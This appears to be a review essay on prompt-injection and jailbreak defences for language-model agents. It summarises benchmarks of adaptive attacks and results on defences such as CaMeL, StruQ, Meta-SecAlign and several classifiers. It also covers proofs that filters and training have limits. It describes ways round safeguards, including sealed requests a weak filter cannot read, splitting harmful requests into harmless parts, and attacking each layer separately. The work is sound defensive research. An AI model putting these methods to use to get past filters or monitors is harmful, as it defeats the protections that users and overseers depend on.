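Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains by learning from a model's replies. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios: 11 involve planted instructions, and most of the others involve leaks of private information. A language model plays the attacker and gets up to 15 rounds. It remembers all previous rounds, but the defending model starts each round afresh, as an email assistant might when a new message arrives. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

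| Defending model | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts but won none of 36, so extra attempts alone do not explain the increase.

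Memory helped the defending models too. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 when it did. A developer could add this memory without changing the model's weights, but it would help less when an attacker can reach the agent through unrelated emails or web pages.

The benchmark also helps explain why models pass static tests so easily. When the researchers replayed inputs from successful contests, the inputs worked 67% of the time against the original model but only 12% against the other two. Attacks developed on one model may therefore be a poor test of another. The models also had different weaknesses. In repeated tests, Gemini accepted forged authority in 26 of 60 contests and Claude in none, whereas Claude revealed a protected password in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3.

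Jain and colleagues judged the defending models by their written responses, without giving them working tools, and ran only five contests for most combinations of models and scenario. The rise over 15 rounds is therefore better established than the ranking of the models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) also found that adaptive attacks defeat agent defences. They tested eight defences and got past each one more than half the time.

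### Guessing whether text is hostile

Many deployment-time fixes, like the trained defences, depend on a model correctly judging which text to obey or which text is hostile. An attacker can keep changing the text until the model judges it wrongly.

Marking untrusted text is the simplest of these fixes. The software adds special markers throughout the newsletter and tells the model not to trust instructions between them. This resembles StruQ without the training. In Google's tests, marking only slightly reduced the success of even static attacks.

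Instructions about which text to trust can work better against particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to prefer its original task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, they fell from 23 to 0 out of 90. In the password scenario, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded with or without the paragraph, presumably because an attacker could obtain the password without contradicting the original task.

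Detectors are meant to find planted instructions before they cause harm. The ones Google tested had middling results overall. One flags improbable sequences of words. Even when the researchers allowed it to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, because fluent prose does not look improbable. Another compared the user's request with the model's response and never read the outside text, so an attacker could not address it directly. It would probably flag a new calendar entry if Maria had asked only for a summary, but the same entry would look normal if she had asked the assistant to deal with her invitations.

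Even small failure rates matter for prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same text to many people and does not need it to work on any particular one. If a planted instruction had a 0.21% chance of working on each recipient's assistant, sending it to 100,000 people would succeed about 210 times.

### Removing the power to do harm

A developer can instead limit what an agent is able to do, so that planted text causes little damage even when it fools the model. OpenAI recommends using Atlas without logging in to websites unless a task requires it, which keeps a hijacked agent out of the user's accounts.

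Asking the user to confirm important actions offers only partial protection. Atlas asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, so the agent cannot do either alone. But the user still has to notice a problem, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. OpenAI's Safe Url makes the decision easier by covering only one kind of harm. According to Blockchain News, when ChatGPT tries to send conversation data to a third party, the system either shows the user exactly what would be sent or blocks the transfer. This would not stop an injection that makes the agent delete a file.

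Automating the confirmation saves effort, but safety again depends on a guess about which actions are safe. Anthropic's browser agent has a setting in which an automated check allows actions that seem low-risk and stops those that look unsafe. This setting is the default in one of Anthropic's products. The check has access to the latest screenshot, so planted text on the page may reach both the check and the main model.

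CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further by controlling how outside text can influence an agent's actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes its division of work between two language models, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the software that connects their work to the tools. Maria's request would go through these steps:

1. A planning model reads her request but none of her emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the unread messages, has them summarised and shows her the result.
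2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools it names.
3. A second model reads the emails and writes the summaries. It has no say in what the agent does next.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each tool call, it checks this against a policy, which might forbid sending private files to an address found in a stranger's email.

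The newsletter may fool the second model completely, but that model cannot add a calendar entry, and the program contains no step that adds one. The first model writes the program before the second reads the newsletter, and the interpreter runs only the steps in the program. This guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well either model resists planted text, including new kinds. Developers can also use CaMeL with a model whose weights they cannot change.

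CaMeL's policy checks are more precise than ordinary permissions. If an agent has permission to send email, a planted instruction can make it send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow an email to one address and block the same email to another, depending on where the address and the contents came from.

This protection prevents the agent from completing some tasks. If Maria says "do what Tom asks in his last email", the planning model has to choose the steps before it knows what Tom wants. Letting it read the email would give Tom, or anyone who can imitate him, control over the plan. The design works well for tasks with predictable steps but poorly for open-ended web research, where each page may determine where the agent should look next. A strict policy can also block legitimate actions, such as sending a form to an address Maria received by email.

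CaMeL also does not guarantee that the information passing through an approved plan is true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes between attacks that give an agent a new task and attacks that feed false content into its current one. If the newsletter falsely says that the sale ends tonight, the summary may repeat it. If Maria asks the assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, the payment is part of the plan, and an attacker who controls the email can supply the wrong account number. A policy could require her to confirm any new account, but someone has to anticipate the problem and write that rule.

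The interpreter can have flaws too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that features of Python, such as errors that change which instructions run next, make it hard to prove how information will flow through a program. It suggests a stricter language that would let developers check that flow before the program runs.

Shi and colleagues recommend combining designs like CaMeL with training. Training can make the second model less likely to pass on a planted falsehood, which limiting its permissions would not prevent. If training fails, the interpreter still blocks any action that the plan or the policy does not allow.

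## What can be proved about the limits of each fix

An experiment can show that one version of a fix failed, but it can't rule out that a later version will work. Some researchers have therefore looked for mathematical proofs that no version could succeed. One proof concerns training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, and another concerns outside filters with much less computing power than the model. Both proofs depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

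### Making bad behaviour rarer

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two simpler models, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The two might reflect different parts of the training data. The probability of a piece of text s is then

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to s, and α is the bad component's share before anyone has typed a prompt. Refusal training can make α very small.

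A prompt changes the shares. Someone who finds a loose page full of threats will guess that it came from a thriller and expect the next page to contain more. Similarly, if the bad component was more likely than the good one to have produced the prompt, the model's answer will depend more on the bad component. After prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds start at 1 to 999, and each line of the prompt multiplies them by e, about 2.7. After n lines the odds are eⁿ/999, so they become even at n = ln 999 ≈ 6.9, or about seven lines. Halving α raises this to ln 1999 ≈ 7.6, so the attacker needs only about 0.7 more lines. The table compares an α of 0.001 with one a thousand times smaller.

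| Lines of prompt | Bad component's share, α = 0.001 | Bad component's share, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |

The theorem itself uses a behaviour score for each sentence, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that each sentence written by the bad component multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average. Some prompt of

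(1/β) (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences will then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With α = 0.001, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 11 sentences.

The theorem doesn't apply if the behaviour is removed entirely, because α is then zero. A prompt works by multiplying the odds, so it can raise them from any positive value but not from zero. This is an argument for keeping knowledge out of the training data instead of training refusals on top of it. Exactly zero is hard to reach, since language models give almost any text some tiny probability. But a small chance of one bad sentence isn't enough for the theorem, which requires a component that keeps behaving badly after every prompt. A model that never learned virology might still contain a component that complies with requests for help with a biological weapon, but an attacker who brought it out would get useless advice.

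The same reasoning limits some deployment-time fixes. A system prompt full of good behaviour raises the good component's share, but an attacker can outweigh it with a prompt whose length is proportional to the system prompt's. A company could also generate n answers and release the best-behaved one. The attacker then needs (ln n)/β more sentences, which is fewer than five for 100 answers when β is 1.

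### How well the mixture fits real models

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of the bad component. Text written by this copy made the original chat model behave worse, roughly as the formula predicts, and about three sentences were enough. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the result supports the mechanism for attitudes. It is weaker evidence about weapons instructions, which developers train models much harder to refuse.

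Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. Safety training may therefore make the bad component rarer but easier to single out. If it cut α from 10% to one in a million and raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would grow only from 2.2 to 2.8 lines. They leave this effect as a conjecture.

The theory fits conversations less well than single messages. In the theory, a model's polite refusals count in favour of the good component, so an attacker needs more text to be sure of success in a conversation. In practice, multi-turn attacks have been among the most effective. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the length it gives is always enough, but shorter prompts might also work. It does suggest that the mixture leaves out something important about how conversations weaken a model's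 refusals.

The assumption that β never falls below a fixed minimum is also doubtful. If the components become harder to tell apart as the text gets longer, each new sentence helps the attacker less and the formula no longer holds. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives a formula for how a model should learn from its prompt if it is weighing up possible tasks in this way. Researchers can use this formula to test whether fine-tuning changes only the weights and leaves the knowledge intact.

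*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) also proves a limit on training. One set of weights cannot exactly meet both a requirement for harmful requests and a different requirement for harmless ones. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour is analytic, a strict form of smoothness. Two analytic functions that agree throughout one region must agree everywhere connected to it, so getting harmful requests exactly right would also determine the behaviour on harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out a model that is almost always right, because a smooth function can come arbitrarily close to different targets in two well-separated regions.

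### Filters weaker than the model

The best-known result against outside checks comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and tries to block those that would lead to a harmful answer. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- It may have learned by trying prompts on the model, but it cannot use the model's weights.
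- It must let through nearly all ordinary prompts, and there are a great many of these.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. Adding computers doesn't speed this up, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Cryptographers have not proved that such puzzles exist, but they have several candidates, including some that may withstand quantum computers. If the model has enough time to open a puzzle and the filter does not, the filter cannot read the request inside.

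A filter that blocks whatever it can't read will stop prompts that look strange, but it will also block some harmless users who send unusual text. The theorem still applies to such a filter. Ball and colleagues prove that a prompt can carry a sealed request and still look exactly like an ordinary one to any filter that fast, so the filter could only stop such prompts by blocking ordinary ones too.

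The 2025 paper proves that every such filter fails for some models. The model in the proof finds sealed requests and obeys them, which the paper concedes may be contrived. It argues that cryptographers have often dismissed a weakness as artificial and then seen someone exploit it, as in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside body might want one filter that works on every model, which a single counterexample would rule out. This is a good argument about regulators, but a weaker one about a company that filters one model it trained itself, because the theorem does not show that the company's model finds and obeys sealed requests. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore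 claims more than the theorem proves.

It is also unclear whether real filters are weak enough for the theorem to apply. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) specify that if the model takes t steps, the filter takes t raised to some fixed power below 1. With a power of 0.5, the filter for a model that takes a trillion steps would take a million. Real filters more often have a fixed fraction of the model's computing power, such as a tenth, and the theorem does not establish whether that gap is wide enough.

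The 2026 version includes small experiments that tested two existing filters on 1,097 known jailbreaks. Llama Guard let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, the rates were 66% to 88% for Llama Guard and 78% to 92% for ShieldGemma. An ordinary program could undo these disguises almost instantly, so the failures probably had more to do with what the filters had learned than with a shortage of computing power.

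Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The theorem covers only filters that cannot see inside the model, so it does not favor training over every deployment-time fix. It leaves out activation probes, which can see inside the model, and self-assessment, where the guard is as powerful as the model. Neither has been proved to work, and the 2025 paper notes that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to align the filter. Training has no guarantee either. According to the 2026 version, an attack inspired by the theorem got past the safety built into several commercial models.

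Ball and colleagues extend their result to filters that rewrite prompts, but only if the hidden request survives the kinds of edit the filter makes. They prove this using watermarks, which are hidden marks in a text that can survive editing. No known watermark survives every edit, so the result does not rule out a filter that freely rewords each prompt, although such a filter might also change what honest users meant.

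### Checking the answer instead

The theorem about output filters is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model. But it requires a kind of harm determined by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far more computation to work out than either has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The harm might appear only once someone carries out the plan.

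The paper that proves the theorem accepts that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't show that a classifier must miss a readable recipe for a nerve agent. It is more relevant to AI agents and advisers whose plans have distant consequences. The same problem affects training in those cases, because a developer who can't tell which plans are harmful can't label them for training.

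In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier and different argument against checking answers. If a user might have a private code that the model can write in, any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in code. A filter that has to be certain must therefore allow every answer or none. They acknowledge that this strict result does not cover a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also argue that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. This follows from a theorem about idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

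A company can avoid both problems by allowing only inputs and outputs from an approved list. The model then becomes a large lookup table, which might suit an airline's booking assistant but not a general chatbot.

### Training and filters together

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to combine the two limits in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They assume that training makes harmful answers rarer but never impossible, and that a filter can examine only a limited number of the model's possible answers before choosing one. Some harmful answers should then always get through, at a rate they call a harm floor. The result can apply only to filters that must usually release something, since a filter that refuses every request lets nothing harmful through.

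Dutt and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence that the share of harmful answers has a floor above zero. They labelled answers as harmful by looking for keywords and signs of compliance, without human judges. On their largest model, the simplest filter cut the harmful share from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 queries and 9% with 64. They describe this as levelling off above zero, but the share was still falling at the largest query budget they tried. They also say their results do not show that alignment is impossible.

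*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a still broader argument by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the checks that keep an AI system secure and aligned. The theorem shows that any fixed system for checking mathematical statements misses some true ones.

Results this general are little help in estimating how much work an attack takes. Someone with enough time can guess any password, but a good one may take longer than anyone will spend. Both systems in AISI's comparison were broken, which fits the claim that some attack always exists, but one took minutes and the other took hours. Wolf's formula comes closest to measuring the work, but it counts the lines in a successful prompt, not the effort of finding them. The proof draws those lines from the bad component, which an attacker doesn't have and must imitate.

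### Harmful results from harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* also describes a problem that affects both kinds of fix. Someone can ask for the parts of a harmful project in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. Much malicious software, for example, consists of functions that ordinary programs need too. A model trained to refuse, or a classifier that reads one exchange, can only allow a harmless part or block it for everyone. Better detection of disguised requests doesn't help, because the person asks for each part openly.

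The attacker still needs to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. In the extreme case, a model that will print single letters can supply every letter of a forbidden document, but the attacker must already know the document to request them in order. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the harm by what the attacker learns. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question rises from p to q, the leak is

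q ln(q/p).

A rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, because the second attacker is still almost certainly wrong. A defence could limit the expected leak by randomly withholding answers, more often when an answer might reveal more. The paper proves that any defence that guarantees such a limit also makes the model less useful to honest users, because they need some of the same information.

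Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculate how steep this trade-off is for a monitor that watches all of a company's traffic. They give the monitor every advantage except knowledge of who will combine the answers. Suppose an attacker needs several parts, and 20 ordinary users ask for the least popular one. If the monitor can't tell the attacker's request from theirs, and the attacker tries only once, the lowest achievable success rate is

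1 − B/20

where B is the average number of those 20 users it blocks. Halving the attacker's chances means blocking 10 of them on average, and stopping the attack completely means blocking all 20.

Retries make attacks harder for a monitor to stop. If each of four parts gets through half the time, an attacker with one attempt at each part obtains all four about 6% of the time. With five independent attempts at each, this rises to 88%. Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies, including one given exact information about what each request would contribute. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of comparable harmless requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones.

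The limit disappears if the monitor can identify which requests belong to the same project. It could then block only the part that completes a harmful project, and ordinary users would lose nothing. Companies can move towards this at deployment by verifying identities, making new accounts harder to get or controlling how people use the answers. Retraining cannot replace these measures because the weights contain no record of who else is asking. If a developer publishes the weights, the only defence left is to leave some of the parts out of the model, which also denies them to people with harmless uses.

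## What happens when the same attackers face both kinds of fix

Setting the same attackers on both kinds of fix is a more direct way to test which is easier to break today, which proofs about ideal filters and training methods can't show. The fairest available comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (released October 2025, USENIX Security 2026), by Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. They attacked three training-time and nine deployment-time defences and got past all 12.

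### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Three kinds of attack were automated. One used the target model's weights to guide its search, one trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model repeatedly revise its best attempts, with up to 800 tries per task. The fourth kind came from more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, who could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

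The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type | Defence | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | Above 95% |
| Instructions | Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | Above 95% |
| Instructions | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
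| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76% to 95% |

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, and static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences in the table.

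The hidden checks depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from the outside text. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95%.

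People did better than an automated search on the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Between them, the participants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. Part of the human advantage came from combining the participants' results. Only three participants attempted every combination. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why the table is not a ranking

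Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences, because they mostly tested each one on its developer's own benchmark. They checked whether circuit breakers withheld harmful information, whether StruQ stopped a model from printing a particular phrase, and whether Meta-SecAlign kept an agent from taking unwanted actions. A difference of a few points between two rows could come entirely from the tasks being different.

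The attackers also had large budgets. The study tested whether anyone could break a defence, not how much work it would take, so a fix that multiplied that work could still count as broken. When attacking a filter, the attackers saw its confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service need not reveal. A company that closed accounts after a few blocked attempts would face weaker attackers than these.

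Most of the defences were academic prototypes. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and are a poor guide to the much larger systems that Anthropic and OpenAI run. The study also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because the attack was bound to fail against them on most of the chosen tasks. All nine deployment-time fixes therefore tried to influence the model's judgment or spot hostile text, and none limited what the agent could do.

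According to Nasr and colleagues, the three training-time fixes also shared a limitation, because all had learned from attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. In image recognition, only methods that searched for new attacks during training had produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack they searched for. The results are strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but they don't show whether the more computationally demanding approach of searching for new ones would work for language models.

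### Switching one layer on and off

A fair comparison of two layers keeps the model and the attack the same and changes one layer at a time. Nasr and colleagues did this in an appendix, using the automated search on 80 AgentDojo tasks. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Meta-SecAlign, the same model after training against injections. They ran each model first without an outside layer and then with each of seven outside layers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and, in brackets, the median number of queries before its first success.

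| Outside layer | Llama 3.3 70B | Same model, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| Text marking | 99% (14) | 99% (37) |
| Repeated request | 100% (17) | 99% (37) |
| Protect AI | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| PromptGuard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |

Retraining alone protected about three of the 80 tasks. The outside layers lowered the attack success rate by 0 to 39 percentage points, with PIGuard lowering it the most. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 57% to 31%, whereas the retrained model completed 73% without any outside layer. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will stop some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep their small advantage if tuned to an acceptable false-positive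 rate.

Retraining had a larger effect on the attacker's effort. It raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, and only PIGuard raised it more. Combining retraining with a filter raised the median further, but never above 93 queries, which a program can still send unattended.

Small differences in this table mean little because the search ran only once per task and its results vary a good deal between runs. The medians leave out every task on which the search failed, and the Protect AI results also exclude some tasks that the filter made impossible. A layer's effect can also depend on the model behind it. Text marking did almost nothing for Llama, but it lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%.

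The human competition also compared agents with and without a defence, but its results are harder to interpret. Adding MELON to one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard added to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text can't make a given attack more likely to work, so the increase must come from differences in who took part and what they submitted. The competition also tested each defence on only one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

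*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) used 2,002 paired AgentDojo runs to test the training in Meta-SecAlign. The training cut the success rate of planted instructions that took effect immediately from 18.7% to zero. But instructions that waited for a later message from the user still succeeded in 11.8% of runs. By then they were part of the conversation history, and the model had been trained to resist only instructions in text arriving from outside. A filter that checked the text on arrival might have removed them.

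Some outside layers have much larger effects than the ones Nasr and colleagues tested, as Anthropic's improved browser safeguards did against known techniques.

### A reply from the developers of Meta-SecAlign

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that adaptive attacks defeat Meta-SecAlign and try the more expensive kind of training. Lead author Sizhe Chen also led the work on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and co-author Chawin Sitawarin helped break both.

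They blame two features of the old training, one of which is its weak, fixed attacks. In the new version, an attacker model gets 240 attempts per training example to hijack the model in its current state, and the model then trains on the best attempt. This took 18 hours on 16 specialised processors for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The researchers reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without searching for new ones.

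The other feature is the loss, which compares the model in training with the original model on the same attacked input. The original is easy to hijack, so staying close to it means staying partly vulnerable. The new loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x₀)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x₀)] )

As in SecAlign's loss, y₁ is the answer to the user's task and y₂ is the answer to the planted instruction. The new term is x₀, the attacked input x with that instruction removed. The model's target is now what the original model would have done without the attack.

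Suppose the original model gives the planted answer with a probability of 80% under attack and 0.1% otherwise, and training has so far cut the probability under attack to 8%. That is a tenfold improvement on 80%, but it is still 80 times the 0.1% that the new loss uses as its baseline, so the new loss keeps pushing harder.

Chen and colleagues tested the two changes separately, so their results compare training with and without each change. The table shows how often an automated search similar to the one used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 1,024 general text tasks.

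| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| With stronger attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| With stronger attacks and the new loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

They then repeated the original study's attack on its 80 agent tasks, and one of that study's authors confirmed that they had reproduced it correctly. The attack succeeded on 65 tasks against the undefended Qwen model, 63 against the Meta-SecAlign version and 7 against the new one. The new model completed ordinary agent tasks about as often as the undefended one. Its training had never included instructions hidden in images, but those attacks never succeeded against it. They succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time against the other two models.

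This is the best public evidence that training alone can withstand adaptive attacks, but it has limits. The defence's developers ran the tests themselves with automated attackers, and people had outperformed the same kind of search in 2025. The agent tests also repeated the user's request after the outside text for all three models, so the 7 failures reflect retraining combined with a simple deployment-time fix. The method assumes that the system always indicates which text the model should trust. A successful attack cost $35 on average, up from $6, which would not deter a serious attacker. On another set of agent tasks, the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

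A separate research group obtained similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes training a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The training used an attacker that was rewarded for varying its attacks. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. The test had only 40 tasks, so one success changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

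Newer filters have done less well in public tests. Chen and colleagues cite success rates for adaptive attacks of 93% against PromptArmor and 83% against DataFilter, two systems that try to remove planted instructions before the agent reads them. That gap partly reflects differences in investment, since neither result shows what a filter could do after training against equally strong attacks.

Results for commercial models vary widely. On the same 80 tasks, the search succeeded 11.3% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 90% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-5.2, but testers ran that model without reasoning and GPT-5.5 with reasoning. OpenAI may also have changed the weights, the checks around them, or both.

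Chen and colleagues conclude that "a model alone can be very robust". They still recommend surrounding it with detectors and with sandboxes that restrict what an agent can reach, because they don't expect any layer to be perfect.

### Two layers that each miss 5%

Suppose a trained model and a classifier each miss 5% of attacks. Together they miss 0.25%, or one in 400, if their failures are unrelated, and 5% if their failures coincide. Between those extremes,

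P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where p is 0.05 and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A correlation of 0.1 is enough to raise the combined rate to 0.7%, almost three times the figure for unrelated failures. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%.

Real correlations can be higher still. OpenAI's two cybersecurity checks on GPT-5.6 seem to have missed mostly the same cases, and its figures imply a correlation of about 0.8. At that correlation, if two layers each missed 5% of cases, about 4% would get past both, so the second layer would add very little. Both of OpenAI's checks are outside the model, and a trained model and a classifier may have fewer misses in common.

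These figures all describe attacks that don't change in response to the defence. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt has a much easier task. With two unrelated layers, an attacker without that information needs an average of 400 tries to get past both at once. An attacker who has it can get past one layer in about 20 tries, keep what worked, and get past the other in about 20 more, for a total of about 40. A third layer would raise the average to 8,000 tries for the uninformed attacker but only to about 60 for the informed one.

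The table shows the chance of getting past two such layers within a given number of tries.

| Tries | Attacker can't tell which layer blocked them | Attacker can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9% |
| 40 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 22% | 96% |
| 400 | 63% | Over 99% |

Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps more when the layers are hard to tell apart. The right-hand column somewhat favors the attacker, because it assumes that changing an attack to defeat one layer never undoes its success against the other.

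In the AgentDojo results, the difficulties of getting past each layer look more like they add than multiply. The search needed a median of 37 queries against the retrained Llama model and 22 against the original model behind Model Armor. Against the retrained model behind Model Armor it needed 70, close to the sum of 59. With PIGuard as the filter, the sum is 82 and the measured median was 93. If the difficulties had multiplied, the medians would have run into the hundreds or the search would have failed much more often. When the attacker can see the filter's verdict and score, as in these tests, the difficulties should merely add.

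McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI and AISI first released in 2025, found that layered safeguards stopped attacks that worked on the model alone, but were much weaker against an attacker who dealt with the layers separately. Their advice to defenders is mostly about withholding information:

- Make every refusal look the same, whether it comes from the model or a classifier. The main model can write the refusal in both cases.
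- Run the remaining checks even after one has blocked a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one it was.
- Restrict access to the safeguard models and close relatives of them, including through public releases and separate moderation services, because attackers can practise on them.
- Make the safeguards different from public models, for example by training them on private data.

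Finishing the remaining checks should add little overhead, since classifiers such as Anthropic's block well under 1% of ordinary traffic. Uniform refusals would be harder on honest users because they would remove explanations such as the notice Claude Fable 5's users get when a classifier blocks a request. That notice helps a biologist understand why the answer got worse, but it also lets an attacker see which layer to work on. Keeping the safeguard models secret makes it harder for outside researchers to find their flaws, and it is impossible for a developer that publishes its classifiers along with its model, because anyone can then test each part separately.
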